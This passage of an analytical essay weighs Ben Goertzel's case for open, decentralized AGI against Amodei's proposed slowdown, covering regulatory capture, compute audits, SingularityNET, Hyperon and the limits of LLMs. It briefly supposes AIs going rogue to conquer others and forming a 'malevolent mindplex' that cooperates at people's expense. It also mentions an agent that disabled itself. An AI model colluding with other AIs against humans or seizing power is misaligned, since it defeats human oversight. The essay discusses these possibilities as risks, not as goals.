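Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX quickly backed the essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. The White House objected. *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook* (Linford, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and adds that the essay had urged Washington to impede China. Some supporters of regulation disliked it too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every proposal benefits Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public.

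### Goertzel's reply to Amodei

Goertzel answered two days after the essay appeared, in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026). He concedes that the people now raising the alarm are practical people who work on real systems, and that they are right that the industry is proceeding without enough care. But he objects that their sincere worry is mixed with self-interest and a kind of elitism. He explains this mixture with a theory of human nature that he worked out on his blog in 2014.

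Following the biologist E. O. Wilson, Goertzel holds that evolution left people with two conflicting tendencies. Selection between individuals favored looking after oneself, while selection between groups favored tribes whose members made sacrifices for one another. The conflict never goes away, and Goertzel borrows Freud's idea that civilization made it worse. In a small band, what was good for one person was roughly good for everybody, but in a society of millions the two often differ. People cope by deceiving themselves, forming a flattering picture of their own motives and giving reasons that fit it.

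On this theory, Amodei can believe he is slowing AI for humanity's sake while doing what suits his company. Goertzel thinks evil is something that happens to people, companies and nations when self-protection or grandiosity gets out of balance, usually in a struggle over limited resources, and he says it has happened to him more than once. So he doesn't conclude that Amodei is a villain, and he infers that finding the right people to control AGI won't solve the problem.

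This is a plausible enough explanation of why people fool themselves, but a weak objection to the slowdown. The theory applies to everyone, so it gives just as much reason to distrust the head of an AGI project who argues against slowing down. Mixed motives also don't show that a slower pace would fail to reduce the risk. They do show that voluntary promises are unreliable, but that is a reason to enforce the slowdown by law, which is roughly Karpf's position. And if organizations usually fall out of balance because of struggles over limited resources, easing the race ought to help.

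Some evidence supports the suspicion in Goertzel's title that the slowdown was never meant to succeed. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (2026), a LessWrong post from later that September, points out that the companies kept releasing models that beat their previous ones after endorsing the idea. This is inconclusive, since Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It had therefore kept the promise that required the least sacrifice, but whether it would give up a commercial lead is still unknown.

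Goertzel's objections to any pause at all don't depend on Amodei's motives. He thinks that halting AGI is "next to impossible" by now, that during a delay people will die whom AGI could have saved, and that humanity may destroy itself by other means in the meantime. Amodei agrees with him about feasibility, and calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". They disagree about whether companies and governments can do something between stopping AI development and leaving it alone.

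### Whether safety policy has concentrated control

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to a test. Companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026, about two weeks after the White House pushed back against Amodei. Amodei wrote in November that the accord called for industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

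So far this does not fit Goertzel's prediction very well. The commitments are voluntary, so they don't require small developers to get anyone's permission. The leading companies were also dominant before the accord existed. Their position rests on money, chips and staff, which they acquired under very little safety regulation.

The prediction could still come true. If the leading companies help write safety standards and Congress then imposes them on everyone, the cost of auditors and safety teams would hurt small competitors most. Amodei's November essay already outlines legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improving AI. Karpf complains that Anthropic wants the government to require practices the company has already adopted. Regulatory capture often starts this way, but a rule that helps the company that proposed it can still be a good one.

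Agreements between competitors about how fast to develop AI are a more direct danger. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Amodei also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That promise should alarm anyone worried about capture, because it means the leaders would stay in the lead.

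Outside auditors may not restrain them much, either. Karpf argues that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff on a fraction of the pay will end up applying for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron. Bank supervisors can restrain banks, he says, because the state sends them and can impose heavy fines. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) partly supports his argument. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether any of its findings depended significantly on redacted information. The public learned more than it would have without an assessment, but it has to trust conclusions it cannot fully check.

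Supporters of a pause can answer that a verified pause would bind the largest laboratories first, because they are at the frontier. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limit would not affect a developer far behind the leaders. It might not apply to Hyperon at all, since Goertzel doesn't want a text predictor at the center of his system. That exemption would benefit him, but it would be a serious gap in the proposal if his approach works.

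*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how outsiders could check a slowdown at the leading AI companies. Each company would log all its computing work in chip-hours, classify it as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, the slowdown cuts the share of computing used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen say the basic method isn't robust enough, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

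Limits on a company's total computing are the best answer to the claim that safety rules must favor the big companies. They avoid the main weakness of thresholds for single models, and they take away part of the leaders' advantage while smaller groups catch up, though the leaders would keep earning money from their existing models. Once the smaller groups reach the frontier, the limits have to cover them too for the slowdown to keep working, and Goertzel's objection applies again.

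### Goertzel's answer on speeding up, and d/acc

In the 2026 debate, Shapira asked Goertzel whether he would turn a dial to speed up or slow down progress in AI. Goertzel wished for "a better dial", because his answer depended on who was developing the AI and how. When Shapira specified that everyone's breakthroughs would arrive in half the time, Goertzel said he would speed it up. He reasoned that the dial would help groups like his as well as big tech and the Chinese government, and he expected to get there before them anyway.

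This reasoning is odd, because if everybody goes twice as fast, the order of arrival doesn't change. Expecting to win removes a reason for holding back, but it isn't in itself a reason to speed up. That reason has to come from the benefits of having AGI sooner, which must be weighed against Goertzel having half as long to get its goals right. If he is wrong about arriving first, speeding everyone up would also bring forward the outcome he says he fears, an AGI built by people thinking mainly about their own wealth and power.

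When asked whether he was an accelerationist, Goertzel said, in effect, that he was not one unreservedly, and placed himself closer to d/acc than to e/acc. E/acc, or effective accelerationism, is the view that technology should advance as fast as possible. D/acc is associated with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the "d" can mean decentralized, defensive or democratic. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people or spread power, and are more cautious about the rest. Goertzel stressed the decentralized sense but added that decentralized projects can be bad too. He thinks accelerating the right sort of AGI would reduce both suffering and the risk of extinction, but accelerating the wrong sort could be harmful.

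Goertzel is most worried about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people can still use these systems for their own ends. He told Shapira that the realistic options for that period are either many groups around the world, each using a human-level AGI in its own way, or Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin each controlling a big one. He is more afraid of the second. Shapira liked the idea of d/acc but found it hard to imagine how power would stay balanced if all those groups had a superhuman AI.

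## Whether an open, decentralized network would be safer and could compete

Since 2017, Goertzel has been building SingularityNET, a network where many independent AI programs can buy and sell services among themselves. It runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and no single party can rewrite.

### How SingularityNET is meant to work

SingularityNET's early documentation and the code for SingularityNET's contracts describe roughly this sequence:

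1. A developer who has, say, a program for recognizing faces adds it to a registry on the blockchain.
2. A customer, who may be a person or another AI program, searches the registry by organization, service name or tag.
3. The two sides negotiate, and sign a description of the work that neither can change afterwards.
4. The customer sends the data, and the provider does the job on its own machines.
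5. The customer pays in the network's token through a contract on the blockchain.

The documentation gives the example of a program that summarizes a company's documents. It writes the final summary but hires four other programs: one to decide what ambiguous words mean, one to pick out names and objects, one to summarize video and one to recognize faces. The customer deals only with the first program, and nobody owns all the parts. According to Techopedia, the marketplace has over 70 services, which is not many for something that might grow into a general intelligence.

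The panel on Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Ben Goertzel* (2021) discussed whether SingularityNET can automate the discovery and understanding of APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. After the wrap-up, the panel spent almost five minutes on "the API problem" and then more than eight on whether intelligence could emerge in the network at all.

The first question is hard to answer because a registry entry can list a program as extracting names from text but omit that it works on news articles and fails on medical records. A human buyer would find this out by trying it, but a program that buys services from other programs thousands of times a day needs the information in a form it can check.

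SingularityNET was already working on this. A Project Catalyst proposal, *An AI Domain Specific Language*, promised that users could write down a problem and have software find and connect the right services. The results summarized in *ai-dsl* are modest, and the project itself describes the work as "mostly exploratory". By May 2021 the researchers could state "trivial properties" of simple arithmetic services in a language that checks such statements automatically. By October 2022 they had proved that a few basic learning algorithms reduce their error as intended.

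Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), a cruder solution, has since caught on. It lets an LLM read a description of an outside tool and then call it, with no proof that the description is accurate. Goertzel told UX Magazine in 2025 that he would have designed it differently, but that getting people to use any such protocol was "kind of a miracle". LLMs thus did a good deal to solve SingularityNET's interface problem, using a standard written by a big AI company.

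A viewer of the 2021 episode raised a good objection to the idea that intelligence could emerge from the network, which is that separately owned modules can't easily learn together. When developers train a neural network, they can trace an error back through every layer and adjust each one. In SingularityNET, the owner of a bad module mainly sees that customers have stopped paying for it, and can't tell from that what to fix. Goertzel plans to build an AGI with Hyperon and run it on the network, so he doesn't now seem to be waiting for intelligence to emerge from the marketplace.

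### A few holders or many

In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel argued that an AGI that many people contribute to and govern is less likely to end up with a narrow, destructive goal. Open code should help too, because outsiders can find faults that a company would miss or hide.

This argument works best for a single system that many people govern together, since anyone with a destructive goal would have to get the others to accept it. But open code also lets people who lose a vote copy the system, change its goals and run their own version. The result is many separate AGIs, and governing one of them jointly gives no protection against the others. Goertzel described this situation to Shapira when discussing the dangerous period before superintelligence, with groups in every country each "striving to do their own thing".

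Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and appeared on Machine Learning Street Talk in August 2025, wants to limit who can obtain dangerous AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material, and that companies guard their models' weights against theft. They worry that AI could give a small terrorist group the skills to make a biological weapon. Publishing the weights of such a model would be irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies.

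Hendrycks doesn't want a single winner either. The same paper argues against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because rivals would see it as a threat to their survival and try to sabotage it. He would prefer a world where several powerful actors have advanced AI and deter one another, and terrorists don't have it. Goertzel could reply that this is just a more respectable description of his second option, in which Trump, Xi and Putin each control a big AGI.

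Some invented numbers illustrate the argument for limiting access. Suppose each holder of a powerful AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe by misusing it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

3 holders: 1 − 0.999^3 ≈ 0.3%

1,000 holders: 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Goertzel could respond in two ways. He could argue that a few powerful holders would each be far more dangerous than an ordinary one. For three of them to be as dangerous together as the thousand, each would need about a 28% chance of causing a catastrophe, or some 280 times the ordinary risk. That isn't absurd, since heads of state already control the nuclear weapons, and an arms race between their AIs would mean the risks weren't independent. If a permanent dictatorship counts as a catastrophe, 28% might even be too low.

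But Goertzel hasn't made that comparison, and some of what he told Shapira suggests an open network could be less safe. To explain why he couldn't estimate the risk of doom without AGI, he wondered what weapons human scientists might invent by 2040 with the help of "ChatGPT version 11". If scientists with a chatbot are that worrying, a thousand groups with human-level AGI ought to be more worrying.

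He could also answer that defenders would stop most attacks. If they stopped 99% of attempts, the risk from a thousand holders would fall to about 1%. They would have to stop 99.7% to reduce it to the 0.3% that three holders pose with no defense. This may be achievable for cyberattacks, where many groups with good AI could find and repair weaknesses. It looks much harder for an engineered virus, since an attacker could release it before defenders had time to make and distribute a vaccine.

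A network without an owner also has nobody who can switch it off after a mistake. Goertzel sees this as protection against governments. He conceded that people might find it either essential or "really scary", depending on how much they trust Trump, Putin and Xi. But someone who distrusts all three could still want a way to shut the network down.

### The mindplex

When Shapira worried about the balance of power, Goertzel answered with the "mindplex", a word Yudkowsky once invented for him to describe something between a mind and a society. AIs on a network could exchange parts of their minds, while people have to communicate slowly, through speech or email. Goertzel also thinks there is a strong mathematical argument that cooperation is more efficient than conflict, because agents who share ideas can solve more hard problems than agents who hide them. He therefore expects superintelligences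 to coordinate far better than human societies do.

Even if Goertzel is right, the mindplex comes too late to help during the period he fears most. When Shapira asked whether one of these AIs was likely to go rogue and try to conquer the rest, Goertzel suspected this was more likely between AGI and superintelligence than afterwards. He expects people will still be using the systems against one another then.

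The efficiency argument also has a familiar gap, because cooperation can benefit a group without being the best choice for each member. Two laboratories that share their research may both do better than two that don't, but each may do better still by using the other's results and hiding its own. If the AIs do cooperate, it may be at people's expense, and Goertzel accepted that there could be a "malevolent mindplex". He is optimistic because he expects the individual AIs to care about humans and other sentient beings, so the safety of the mindplex depends on the same unproven claim about goals as the rest of his case.

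Close coordination might even remove a safeguard. Having many AIs is attractive because some can restrain others that go wrong. AIs that routinely swap parts of their minds are less independent, and a bad change in one could spread to all of them.

### Hyperon, OmegaClaw and the money

Goertzel expects his group to reach AGI before the big companies do. The software he has described so far gives little reason to agree.

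Hyperon stores knowledge as a graph of connected items, which neural networks, logical reasoning and evolving programs can all work on. Its developers use MeTTa, a programming language that Goertzel's team designed partly so that programs could modify themselves. In 2025 he told UX Magazine that a fast compiler and a version of the graph spread over many machines had only just begun to work, and that his team could run programs on a billion nodes and links. By the 2026 debate the team had spent three years on this infrastructure and was starting to move two decades of AGI prototypes onto it. The project's central bet, still mostly untested, is that these older methods will become much more capable when they run together at scale. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel and Trent McConaghy on a Crypto Merger for AGI/ASI*, recorded in 2024, he thought Hyperon could get to AGI in two years, a period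 that has now passed, though he added that things often take longer than he expects.

OmegaClaw, the agent that sometimes disabled itself, is easier to try out. Goertzel liked the idea of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs an LLM in a loop with various tools, but thought its code was "a horrible mess". His colleague Patrick Hammer wrote OmegaClaw as a version of it in a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa, mainly adding a symbolic memory of what the agent did, why it did it and what the user said. Goertzel told Shapira that this was the first time in his AGI career that a system had shown far more capability than he thought he was putting into it. He planned a developer release within about three weeks and a product by the end of the summer.

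Goertzel had no measurements of the improvement. He said it didn't necessarily show up on benchmarks, but that ChatGPT hadn't led the benchmarks at first either. However, ChatGPT had a million users within about five days, and OmegaClaw lacked that kind of evidence. Goertzel also said the system is much less interesting in a sealed box, because it gets a lot of its ability from looking things up on the internet. This creates a problem for his plan to learn safety by experimenting with early systems, since the experiments that teach him most are the ones in which a mistake can affect other people.

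Goertzel's newest organization, OpenBGI (for "open beneficial general intelligence"), is meant to bring in the money and computing power that SingularityNET can't supply. He described it as what OpenAI should have been. It has a for-profit and a nonprofit part, and he was still trying to write agreements that would stop the for-profit from overpowering the nonprofit once AGI arrives.

SingularityNET also belongs to the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance, which it formed in 2024 with two other blockchain projects, Fetch and Ocean Protocol. They merged their tokens but remained separate organizations. According to The Jim Rutt Show, the combined tokens were then worth about $4.2 billion. Although the alliance is decentralized, it needed centralized exchanges to agree even to rename the merged token. Ocean withdrew in October 2025. When Shapira checked in 2026, the token's market value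 was $541 million, about 87% lower, though Ocean's departure makes the two figures hard to compare exactly.

The token's price matters because SingularityNET pays some developers out of tokens it kept when it first sold them to the public. Goertzel also has a financial stake in the dispute, because his organizations hold the token and OpenBGI has a commercial arm. He imagines customers paying perhaps $500 a month for an AI assistant, with the system converting their dollars into tokens in the background. If investors come to believe that ownerless AGI is safe and near, the token should gain value.

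Goertzel doesn't expect to raise as much as OpenAI or Anthropic. He hopes to win the way Linux did, with a large community of volunteers, and to borrow the processors in people's phones and laptops. But while people can write software at home on ordinary computers, training a leading neural network takes thousands of chips exchanging data very quickly, so Linux is a poor precedent for it. Hyperon may need less of that, but Goertzel says his work now needs "a lot more compute". Volunteers also don't solve the problem facing his friend Josef Urban, who, Goertzel told Shapira, wants to create an open, computer-checked version of all known mathematics but can't afford the server time.

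### What LLMs lack

A small project could still win if the big companies are building the wrong thing. Since ChatGPT appeared, Goertzel has suspected that they are. In January 2023, he wrote that ChatGPT was "missing the core of cognition", and in October 2024 he called OpenAI's o1 "A Big Step, But Not Exactly Towards AGI". He told Shapira that LLMs are bad at grounding their reasoning in reality, at several kinds of memory, at learning continually, and at creativity.

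Goertzel's complaint that LLMs recombine what people fed into them "in a shallow way" has held up worst. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach but said Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians had been recombining the known ideas for more than 150 years without finding a proof. Goertzel had told UX Magazine that an AI that did 90% of human jobs still wouldn't be generally intelligent if it couldn't do the small part of human work that advances science and culture, and proving the Riemann hypothesis is an example of that work.

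The proof fits his remarks on grounding better. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Goertzel had already said that LLMs do well in mathematics and programming when developers pair them with a proof checker or something that runs the code, because this other software gives them contact with reality. He also cited a leak of about 600,000 lines of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as evidence that companies add a great deal to the bare model. He seems to be right, but if such additions are enough, the companies can reach AGI without putting anything like Hyperon at the center.

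The results for memory are similar. Leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. Six months later GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score, but only when the test setup kept its reasoning from one request to the next. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on an adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one. A model does much worse when its earlier reasoning is lost, as Goertzel would expect, and fairly simple outside software corrects most of the problem.

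His point about continual learning still holds despite these results. Developers usually train an LLM, freeze its weights and then release it, whereas a brain keeps changing as it works. A model can work out the rules of a game during a test and still have the same weights afterwards. Goertzel blames backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting weights, which tends to make a network forget old skills as it acquires new ones. He is developing an alternative called predictive coding, in which each part of a network predicts the activity of its neighbors and adjusts itself to reduce the error. He hopes this will let an LLM update itself during a conversation, but he told Shapira that people had not yet scaled up predictive coding.

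Another of his examples now looks doubtful. In 2024 he complained on The Jim Rutt Show that o1 did very badly in obscure programming languages, whereas a person who knew as many other languages would adapt. Goertzel's own project, OmegaClaw, rewrites its code in MeTTa, a very obscure language, while talking to a user. If the LLM inside it writes much of that code, as seems likely, the project is evidence that LLMs have improved at programming in obscure languages.

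Goertzel's AGI Society was cautious about Astra in its September assessment. It reported that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. OpenAI's figures for other tests ranged from 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath to 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society compared these results with tests proposed since Turing, including one by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage in which success at eight of ten very different tasks would count as strong evidence of generality. It found no generally accepted test of AGI, and noted that ARC Prize doesn't regard a top score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI.

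The assessment also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. A stronger internal OpenAI model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra had formalized and verified it. The warning is fair to make about Astra, but it's less useful as an argument against the companies' approach, since Goertzel also wants to build an AGI from several systems working together.

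Mixing methods has some independent support. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built a program without a neural network and tested it on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone. Such cheap methods would suit a network of home computers. But GPT-6.2 Astra scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so the hybrid's advantage for now is its price.

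### Open weights are not a decentralized network

Companies such as Moonshot in China and Mistral in France train models in large data centers and then publish the weights. These open models come closer to the leaders than the kind of AI Goertzel is building. The best of them are Chinese and trail the strongest public models by some months. The Rundown AI reported in December 2026 that Amazon's Ergo, an American open model, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost.

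Anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify an open-weight model without asking permission, so these models already spread power in the way Goertzel wants and Hendrycks fears. A project like OmegaClaw can use one as its LLM. But a single company still decides how to train each model and whether to release the next. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if American rules cut off its access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. A network without an owner wouldn't depend on Moonshot's decisions, but it would probably need the same chips to train models as good as Moonshot's.
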